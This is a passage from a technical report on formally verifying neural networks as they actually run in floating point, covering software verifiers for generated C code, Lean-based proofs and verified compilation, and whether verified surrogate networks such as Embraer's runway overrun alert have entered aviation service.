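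For a network like the load estimator, engineers could replace such a measurement with Murray's rounding bound, which is guaranteed to hold for every input in a region. They would still have to confirm that the compiled program uses the assumed number format and rounding mode and does not merge operations. This is easier with generated C code and optimization switched off, as in the helicopter study. The ReLU network has an advantage that the measurements do not show, because a complete verifier can prove its limit and an existing method can bound its rounding error. For the LSTM network, engineers would need other methods for both.

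## Proving properties of the program that runs

Murray's rounding bound extends a proof about the ideal network to the program, as long as the program's arithmetic matches the bound's assumptions. A more direct approach is to prove the property for the program itself. Some researchers apply general-purpose software verifiers to a network's C code. Others define the network inside a proof assistant, so they can run the same definition they reason about.

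### One network, many programs

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "implementation gap" for the execution gap plus any export errors. Most verification papers prove a property of an exported ONNX file and assume that it also holds for the original implementation, although ONNX provides no way to translate the file back. The file also leaves much of the computation unspecified. For example, ONNX's documentation defined convolution in a single sentence that said little more than that the operation turns an input and a filter into an output.

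Two programs for softmax can return different results even if their formulas are equal over the real numbers. One applies the formula directly, while the other first subtracts the largest score from every score. In 32-bit arithmetic, e¹⁰⁰ and e⁹⁹ are too large to represent, so for the scores 100 and 99 the first program divides infinity by infinity and returns an error value. The second returns 0.731 and 0.269. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the only way to tell which version a library uses is to read its low-level source code. They also cite evidence that the choice of convolution method on a graphics chip can vary from run to run, and that ONNX Runtime offers no way to keep the choice constant.

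Another problem can arise in the code that prepares the network's inputs. A property may concern an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, while the network receives rescaled distances. If the rescaling code contains a mistake, the proof covers the wrong region. Cordeiro and colleagues call this problem the embedding gap, and running the surrogate does not close it.

If engineers had the source code of every library the program uses, they could in principle run a software verifier on the whole program. Cordeiro and colleagues warn that these verifiers have difficulty handling networks because of their size, and some of these researchers helped measure how much difficulty.

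### Verifying the C code

A software verifier takes a program and a condition that must hold when the program runs, then searches for a proof or a counterexample. Unlike most neural network verifiers, it models each number as 32 bits and accounts for the rounding in each addition.

Piecewise-linear networks lose their theoretical advantage at this level. A program with 32-bit inputs has finitely many possible inputs, and a tanh routine is a sequence of rounded operations and branches. A complete answer therefore exists in principle for tanh as well as ReLU, regardless of Tarski's problem, but finding it is still difficult in practice.

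In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues measure this difficulty with NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 C programs. The programs range from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each program has its own property to check, and the property holds in 450 programs and fails in 462. The researchers generated the network code with keras2c and a similar tool, onnx2c, which the helicopter team also used.

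To score the verifiers, they needed to know the correct answers in advance, and they established them in several ways:

- For mathematical functions and activation functions, they checked every possible 32-bit input. They also ran networks with a single input on every value in the relevant interval.
- They built other networks around a known answer. Some encode a logic puzzle, for example, so the property fails exactly when the puzzle has a solution.
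- They took 331 programs from the neural network verification competition. Where a competition tool had found a counterexample, they ran it through the C code to confirm the violation.

The last method also gives some indication of how often the execution gap matters. Of 208 properties with reported counterexamples, 206 had at least one that still worked in C, and the researchers removed the other two. They had no such check for the 125 competition properties labeled as true, so they relied on verifiers that reason about real numbers.

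### A function that decreases only in the program

SoftSign, or x/(1 + |x|), is an S-shaped curve that takes less computation than a sigmoid. It never decreases over the real numbers, but Manino and colleagues give two inputs between which the 32-bit version decreases.

Let u = 2⁻²⁰, the spacing between neighboring 32-bit numbers from 8 to 16. The inputs are 15 and 15 + 3u, or about 15.0000029.

1. For the first input, 1 + 15 is exactly 16, and 15/16 is exactly 0.9375.
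2. For the second, the exact sum is 16 + 3u. The spacing doubles above 16, so this sum lies halfway between 16 + 2u and 16 + 4u. The standard rule for ties chooses 16 + 4u, whose last binary digit is 0.
3. The program then divides 15 + 3u by 16 + 4u. The denominator is slightly too large, so the quotient rounds to 0.93749994.

The larger input therefore gives the smaller output. The exact value is about 0.93750001.

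The error arises because x appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and the program rounds the denominator separately. On a rising line segment, ax + b, x appears only once. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the program's output cannot decrease along the segment. ReLU and hard tanh cannot decrease anywhere. A surrogate with many segments can still drop in the last digit at a knot, where the program switches to another line with its own rounding.

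The example also casts some doubt on the benchmark's own answers. The benchmark includes 40 Hopfield networks, which restore damaged patterns of signs. Manino and colleagues determined the correct answers for these by testing only the two most extreme inputs, reasoning that the output can never fall when an input rises. Half of these networks use SoftSign, for which this isn't strictly true in 32-bit arithmetic, so a few answers could be wrong if the limit lies very close to the extreme output.

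### How the eight verifiers did

The researchers ran eight verifiers from the 2024 software verification competition, with up to 900 seconds of processor time per program. On average, a verifier gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3%, and no answer for the rest, so more than a fifth of the answers were wrong.

The verifiers' results varied widely around this average. CBMC gave 371 correct answers, almost half of the total, but also 121 wrong ones. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. All the authors have worked on ESBMC, though they ran the competition version without changes.

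The table gives the results by type of program, averaged over the eight verifiers, with ESBMC's correct answers in the last column.

| Type of program | Activation | Programs | Correct | Incorrect | Solved by ESBMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | Various | 86 | 42% | 4% | 72 |
| Activation functions | Various | 57 | 25% | 16% | 27 |
| Mathematical functions | None | 58 | 16% | 14% | 25 |
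| Networks with limited sensitivity | ReLU | 108 | 10% | 0% | 16 |
| Logic puzzles | ReLU | 96 | 8% | 4% | 16 |
| Approximations of a polynomial | ReLU | 96 | 7% | 0% | 6 |
| Hopfield networks | tanh or SoftSign | 80 | 6% | 4% | 0 |
| Competition: learned control | ReLU | 296 | 3% | 0% | 0 |
| Competition: probability density | ReLU | 35 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

ReLU networks have a small advantage here. Across the three types of ReLU network built for the benchmark, the verifiers answered 8% correctly and 1.4% incorrectly, compared with 6% and 4% for the Hopfield networks. But the Hopfield networks also differ in structure, since each feeds its output back into itself for up to four steps. The verifiers did worse on the larger ReLU networks from the competition than on either group, so size seems to matter more than the activation function.

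ReLU did not prevent wrong answers either. CBMC reported 24 false violations on the logic-puzzle networks, as many as on the Hopfield networks. The only false proofs, in which a verifier certified a property that fails, were also on the logic-puzzle networks, and the verifier PeSCo produced all ten.

The networks that ESBMC solved are tiny. The largest logic-puzzle network it could have solved has 706 parameters. It solved only the six simplest polynomial problems, and the smallest polynomial network has four hidden units and 13 parameters. For comparison, the ACAS Xu networks that Reluplex handled in 2017 have about 13,000 weights each.

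Progress has been uneven. The 2023 version of ESBMC gave 436 correct answers but also 295 wrong ones, including 210 false proofs, because of a programming error in a general proof technique. Nobody noticed the error until an earlier version of the benchmark appeared. The 2025 version solved 231 programs with ten mistakes, and the 2026 version solved 114 with none.

### Supplying the code for tanh

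The C standard does not specify how accurate tanh must be, so verifiers handle calls to it differently. Some do not analyze programs that call it. CBMC assumes that most library functions can return any number, sometimes within a plausible range, so it may report a violation that depends on a value tanh never returns.

Manino and colleagues therefore added C code for tanh, the exponential and other functions, taken from one of two libraries, MUSL and CORE-MATH. The table gives the number of correct and wrong answers over all 912 programs.

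| Verifier | No library code | With MUSL | With CORE-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 correct, 121 wrong | 354 correct, 25 wrong | 375 correct, 69 wrong |
| Pinaka | 115 correct, 82 wrong | 123 correct, 5 wrong | 112 correct, 24 wrong |
| ESBMC | 162 correct, 0 wrong | 147 correct, 3 wrong | 131 correct, 0 wrong |
| PeSCo | 49 correct, 10 wrong | 46 correct, 45 wrong | 48 correct, 10 wrong |
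| All eight | 793 correct, 225 wrong | 716 correct, 95 wrong | 718 correct, 103 wrong |

The added code removed most of the false alarms from CBMC and Pinaka, but it did not help the verifiers solve more problems. They now had to analyze the polynomials and bit operations inside each function, which takes longer. Much of the overall decline came from three verifiers that stopped returning definite results on any program with the MUSL code, even programs that never call tanh. PeSCo's false proofs rose from 10 to 27, which made it more dangerous to rely on.

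A proof that includes the code for tanh applies only to that code, so the engineer must install the same library. Even then, the proof covers only the C source, and the compiler can change the arithmetic.

### One definition for proof and execution

ESBMC's false proofs show the risk of trusting a large verifier. A proof assistant reduces this risk by having a small core program, the kernel, check every step of a proof. Lean is both a proof assistant and a programming language, so the same definition of a network can be used to run it and to prove properties of it. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that does this.

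In TorchLean, a user writes a network much as in PyTorch. For a layer such as ReLU(Wx + b), TorchLean stores a list of operations: multiply by W, add b, apply ReLU. The definition of each operation doesn't specify the kind of number it works on. With real numbers, the list defines the ideal network. With intervals, the same list computes bounds on the output for a region of inputs. With 32-bit numbers, it computes what a standard processor should return.

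For the last case, TorchLean has its own model of 32-bit arithmetic, IEEE32Exec, which defines every basic operation on bit patterns, including rounding, infinities, error values and the separate codes for +0 and −0. Users can run these definitions in Lean and prove theorems about them. George and colleagues proved that each core operation gives the exact result rounded to 32 bits, provided the result is finite. They can therefore calculate a rounding bound with ordinary real-number mathematics and apply it to the executable model.

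| Part of TorchLean | Status |
|---|---|
| 32-bit model rounds the exact result correctly | Proved for core operations with finite results |
| Translation of a user's program into the list of operations | Proved for a restricted class of programs |
| Bounds on the outputs over a region | Proved for some operations |
| Evidence from outside verifiers | Checked by a program in Lean |
| Processor, graphics chip and their libraries match the 32-bit model | Trusted |

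The last row is the execution gap described earlier. TorchLean can run a network quickly on a graphics chip by calling unverified code. George and colleagues openly assume that this code agrees with the model, and engineers can test that assumption. Smooth activations add another assumption, because TorchLean relies on an outside library for rigorous bounds on functions such as the exponential.

The examples are small. One is a digit classifier with 64 inputs, ten outputs and no hidden layer. TorchLean certified that small changes to the image do not alter its classification for 318 of 360 test images. On 30 problems about larger digit classifiers from the verification competition, bounds computed in Lean were enough to prove six. An outside verifier found bounds sufficient for 13, but these count as TorchLean results only once Lean has checked them. The Lean calculations for these 30 problems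 used the machine's fast built-in arithmetic instead of the proved model.

One stage of refining a controller of width 100 took about 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds with the proved model, IEEE32Exec, roughly 80,000 times as long. IEEE32Exec is useful as a reference for what the program should compute, but it is too slow to control a machine in real time.

When *TorchLean* appeared, Lean's kernel could not reason about the language's built-in floating-point numbers. Lean 4.34.0 includes logical models of them, and *FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, 2026) proves that addition and subtraction of finite numbers in these models match its own verified arithmetic. FloatLib's arithmetic also matched an independent test suite on all of the more than 102 million calculations compared. The proofs still do not cover Lean's compiler or the processor's instructions, and FloatLib's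 fast routines for elementary functions in ordinary binary formats have no proof that they round correctly.

### Verified compilation

A verified compiler comes with a proof that the program it produces behaves like its source. Recent work provides such proofs for some of the steps in compiling a network to machine instructions.

Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, had language models write GPU code and prove in Lean that it matches a TorchLean definition in 32-bit arithmetic. The 30 tasks included activation functions, matrix products, and matrix products followed by a few simple steps. Given up to five attempts per task, Claude Opus 5 proved a match for all 30 and GPT-5.6 Terra for 18. A separate tool checked that parallel threads cannot interfere with each other. Claude Opus 5 passed both checks on 22 tasks and GPT-5.6 Terra on 11.

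This kind of proof catches errors that real-number reasoning misses. In one task, the model implemented ReLU by replacing y with 0 whenever y < 0. This is correct over the real numbers, but floating point has a −0 that is not less than 0, so the code returned −0 where the definition required +0. The proof failed, and the model eventually rewrote the code.

Smooth functions passed too, but their proofs need an assumption that the proofs for ReLU and hard tanh don't. Because Lean has no exact model of the chip's exponential routine, the proof treats it as an unknown function and shows that the code and the definition apply it to the same numbers. This is enough if both use the same routine. When GPT-5.6 Terra replaced the usual exponential with a faster, less accurate one, the check treated the two as different functions and rejected the code.

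Browne and colleagues still have to trust the program that translates the chip code into Lean and replaces parallel execution with a sequential version. They also prove matches only for individual building blocks, not for whole networks.

Many devices have special hardware for neural networks, and compilers for these devices must replace parts of a network with instructions for that hardware. *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (2026) presents a prototype that checks such replacements with an automated solver. The prototype covers two open-source designs, FlexASR and HLSCNN. The researchers had few designs to choose from because they knew of only one project that had published formal descriptions of such hardware, and it covered three designs.

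For ordinary processors, engineers can generate C code from the network and compile it with a general verified compiler. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents ported one such compiler to Lean in six weeks. These compilers are not specific to neural networks, so they work equally well for a smooth network and its surrogate. None of these projects provides one proof that covers every step from a network's definition to the instructions that run.

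### Whether a surrogate makes these proofs easier

Whether the surrogate is easier for a software verifier to check depends on how it is built. The tanh controller in the motor example has 513 weights and constants. Its coarse surrogate, written as an ordinary ReLU network, has 6,145, far more than any network that ESBMC solved. A program could keep the original 513 numbers and select the right segment by comparison, but the verifier would then have to consider up to 14 cases at each of 64 units. Hard tanh adds no weights and has only three cases per unit, so it is the only one of these replacements likely to make the C code easier to verify. Even with hard tanh, the benchmark suggests that software verifiers are unlikely to handle networks much larger than this one.

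In Lean, piecewise-linear activations mainly spare engineers extra assumptions about the exponential. The benefit is modest because engineers still have to trust the compiler and the hardware. Language models now write Lean proofs quickly, which suggests that today's size limits may not last long.

At present, combining a complete verifier with a rounding bound, as for the image classifiers, is more practical than using a software verifier to search every input of a whole network. Program-level proofs like those of Browne and colleagues, which already succeed for individual layers, could then establish that each layer's code performs the operations that the bound assumes.

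## Which verified surrogates have entered service

None of the networks in the earlier sections is known to have entered service with a proof, nor is any neural network that aviation regulators have approved or are now examining. The closest case is a runway alert for Embraer airliners, but neither the company nor its regulators appear to have published a proof about the networks inside it.

A network would have to pass four tests to count as a verified surrogate in service:

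1. Replacement: it took the place of a smooth network, or of another original that is harder to verify or run.
2. Proof: someone formally proved a stated property of it.
3. Identity: the network in the proof is the one that runs.
4. Service: it runs in regular operation, not in a laboratory or a trial.

### The Embraer runway alert

A runway overrun awareness and alerting system warns pilots that the aircraft may not stop before the end of the runway. Under the UK CAA's *CS 26 205 Runway overrun awareness and alerting systems*, the system must use the aircraft's energy to calculate in real time where it will stop, compare that point with the end of the runway, and warn the crew before and after touchdown.

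On December 29, 2025, Brazil's civil aviation authority, ANAC, announced a special condition in connection with approving Embraer's version. A special condition sets requirements for technology that the ordinary rules do not cover. The system uses multilayer perceptrons, fully connected networks like the motor controller in the earlier example. Embraer froze them, so they do not learn in flight. They help produce warnings for the pilot and cannot move the aircraft's controls.

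European approval followed in July 2026. *EASA Certifies Embraer's Runway Overrun Alert System for the E2 Jet Family* (De Vries, 2026) reports that it covers the E190-E2 and E195-E2. According to Air Data News' *EASA approves runway overrun warning system for Embraer E2 jets*, European airlines may now put the system into service. That article does not mention neural networks, but we can fairly safely infer that the European approval covers the networks in ANAC's notice, because both Air Data News and AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer's E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) describe it as following ANAC's approval.

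The networks in Embraer's alert probably replace a performance model that needs more computation and memory, since ANAC explains that the company chose them because they calculate quickly and use little memory. But the notice doesn't identify an original model or an activation function, and it doesn't mention a proof. Permission to use the system also doesn't show that an airline has already flown with it.

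### What Airbus proved about braking distance

Airbus has studied a very similar problem and published more of the details. Ducoffe (2022), in *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation*, explains that the physics models validated by authorities need too much memory and computing time to run on board, so engineers train a small network to reproduce the braking distance. If the network's estimate is too short, the crew may believe the runway is long enough when it isn't. An estimate that is too long is less dangerous, so engineers must prove that the network never gives a shorter distance than the physics model.

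This property refers to the original, because the physics model defines which answers are safe. The engineers therefore still have to bound the difference between the surrogate and the original, at least in one direction. In the motor example, running the surrogate made the difference between the two networks irrelevant to the proof.

In one statistical approach, the researchers added a fixed distance to every estimate, just large enough to remove all underestimates from a set of 181,000 calibration samples. Before this shift, the networks underestimated the distance in 53 to 55% of test cases. Afterwards they did so in at most 1 in 100,000, and a theorem limited the true probability to 4 in 10,000 for landings drawn from the same distribution. The shift also raised the mean squared error from between 5 and 6 to 94, even with a training method designed to limit the loss of accuracy.

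The formal approach relies on braking distance increasing with speed. Suppose the physics model gives 852 meters at 120 knots and 1,000 meters at 130 knots. At speeds in between, the aircraft needs at most 1,000 meters. If a verifier proves that the network outputs at least 1,000 meters throughout that interval, the network cannot underestimate the distance there. Engineers need to run the physics model only at the upper end. However, the network then overestimates the distance at 120 knots by at least 148 meters. Ducoffe lists a root mean squared error of 445.7 for a network trained for this kind of guarantee, compared with 3.3 for one trained normally.

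The Airbus researchers also checked whether the network's estimate always rises when it should. They used an exact method that works only with piecewise-linear activations, and a commercial solver finished the check in under ten hours on a laptop. But Ducoffe notes that engineers widely use SoftSign, the S-shaped function from the C benchmark, in SCADE, which the helicopter team used to rebuild its weight estimator. An engineer with a SoftSign network in SCADE would have to replace the activations or use a verifier that may return no answer.

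### PilotEye and approval by testing

PilotEye uses a camera and neural networks to warn pilots about other aircraft, including gliders that do not transmit their position. The Swiss company Daedalean developed it with the American manufacturer Avidyne. According to Daedalean, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and EASA both issued formal papers on its application in April 2022. AIN (2025) reported that by June 2025 Daedalean had completed two of four audits and expected approval by the end of that year.

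AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, written in late 2025, reports that a third audit had begun and that no regulator had yet certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aviation. In January 2026, Aerospace Testing International reported that Destinus, a maker of unmanned aircraft, had completed its purchase of Daedalean. No approval of PilotEye appears to have been announced since.

Even if approved, PilotEye would not be a verified surrogate. It supplements existing traffic warnings instead of replacing a network that is harder to verify, and its developers rely on tests. Bas Gouverneur, then Daedalean's chief executive, told Scerri (2025) in *Inside Daedalean’s push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* that the developers check the trained algorithm on a separate dataset and then lock it. Locking it ensures that they install the version they tested, but does not prove anything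 about how it behaves on inputs outside the dataset.

### The candidates compared

| Candidate | Replacement | Proof | Identity | Service | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embraer runway alert | Probably, for a heavier calculation | None published | Unknown without a proof | Approved; airline use unconfirmed | ANAC, December 2025; de Vries, July 2026 |
| Airbus braking-distance networks | Yes, for a physics model | Yes, no underestimates for some networks | Not shown | No, research | Ducoffe, November 2022 |
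| PilotEye | No, adds a function | None published | No proof to match | No approval reported | AOPA, late 2025; Aerospace Testing International, January 2026 |
| ACAS Xu networks | Yes, for a table | Yes for some properties; others are false | No installation reported | No, early prototype | Katz and colleagues, 2017; Bak and Tran, 2022 |
| HCAS and VCAS networks with safety nets | Yes, for tables | Yes, by checking every grid point | On a workstation only | No, demonstration | Christensen and colleagues, 2026 |
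| Power converter controller | Yes, for predictive control | Yes, convergence to the target | Yes, apart from rounding and replication checks | No, one hardware test | Schwan and colleagues, 2022 |
| Helicopter load and weight estimators | No | No | No proof to match | No, study | Valot and colleagues, 2025 |
| MobileNetV3 with hard-swish | Yes, for swish | None reported | No proof to match | Designed for phones | *Searching for MobileNetV3*, 2019 |
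| Falcon and Llama with ReLU | Yes, for GELU and SiLU | None reported | No proof to match | No, research | Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2023 |

No candidate passes all four tests. The power converter controller comes closest on technical grounds, because Schwan and colleagues ran a network whose convergence they had proved. The controller lacks only a replication check and regular use. Embraer's alert is closest to everyday operation, but it is unknown whether anyone has proved a property of it.

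MobileNetV3 shows how a simpler activation can spread without any proof. Its developers wanted speed on phones, and hard-swish is not even piecewise linear.

A team can also verify one version of a system and install another. For ACAS Xu, researchers proved properties of the networks, but the system as designed uses a table, so those proofs do not apply to it. Using SoftSign in SCADE creates a similar risk, since a team could verify a ReLU version and ship the SoftSign one. No documented product is known to have this mismatch.

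The table does not cover neural controllers in satellites, drones, factories, cars or medical devices, and one of them might pass. Companies may also verify and use controllers in their own machines without publishing anything. Gouverneur told Scerri that Daedalean is very active in unmanned and military markets that do not require certification. A network could enter service in those markets without a public approval.

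### Why approved networks lack proofs

Regulators are starting with functions for which testing can provide much of the evidence. Daedalean is seeking approval for PilotEye at level C, the highest level that the planned industry standard, ED-324, will cover at first. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) gives the example of a level C runway detector that may miss a runway in at most 1 in 10,000 approaches. About 30,000 independent test approaches without a miss would demonstrate this with 95% confidence.

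By the same calculation, a function whose failure could be catastrophic would need far more testing. In their example, a wrong pitch angle may occur in at most one approach in a billion, and showing this would take about three billion test approaches. A proof would be most valuable for such functions, but the planned standard does not cover them.

EASA has a separate scale for how much authority an AI system has. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems team with them, and Level 3 systems are largely automated. ANAC places Embraer's alert at Level 1. In *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (2024), Bello, Geißler and colleagues did not expect the first approval at Level 2 or the lower part of Level 3 until 2035. A controller that replaces predictive control acts without waiting for a person, so it would probably belong near the top of the scale.

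Another difficulty is that engineers need a precise requirement before they can prove anything. Aviation's existing software rules depend on tracing each requirement to particular lines of code and to the tests of those lines. Durand and colleagues point out that this does not work for weights learned from data. In a case study of a network that reads runway signs, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel similarly found several aspects of machine learning incompatible with current design assurance standards.

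A formal proof could help because it connects a requirement directly to the network's behavior without assigning a meaning to each weight. It is easy to write down the requirement that a braking-distance estimate must not be shorter than the physics model's, but for PilotEye, no formula describes every image that contains a glider. Durand and colleagues observe that most verification methods consider small changes to individual pixels and miss changes such as a difference in brightness. They also describe formal verifiers as slow and limited to small ReLU networks. They chose a statistical method that only has to run the network, so it works with any activation function.

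Network size matters less for simple estimators. Ducoffe says networks that replace engineering models have about 50,000 parameters, while Gouverneur told AOPA that AI systems have millions. Training can make verification much faster. When Airbus checked 304,000 boxes of ACAS Xu inputs, a complete verifier took 198 hours for the network from the Reluplex work and 4 hours and 20 minutes for one trained on deliberately difficult inputs. Such a delay is tolerable for a product that takes years to approve.

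For small networks, the bigger problem may be ensuring that verified properties still hold once the network is running on the aircraft. Ducoffe warns of bugs in the solvers and in the conversion between network formats, and says that tools aimed at data scientists give no assurance that a property still holds on the embedded processor. The later helicopter study did not extend a proof to the processor either.

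Regulators do not seem opposed to formal methods. An EASA research project on approving machine learning, which published its final report in May 2024, used ACAS Xu as one of three test cases. A 2023 report by EASA and Collins Aerospace identified formal methods as an efficient way to meet some of EASA's objectives. The industry standard is still a draft, so a company that wants to use a proof has to agree on the details with the regulator.

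Many projects also have a simpler option than a surrogate, such as decision diagrams for ACAS Xu, direct verification of a smooth controller, or training with ReLU from the start, so few need to replace a smooth network and prove something about the replacement. A physics model that is too demanding for an aircraft's computer is a more promising case, because engineers have to replace it anyway and can choose a piecewise-linear network from the beginning.
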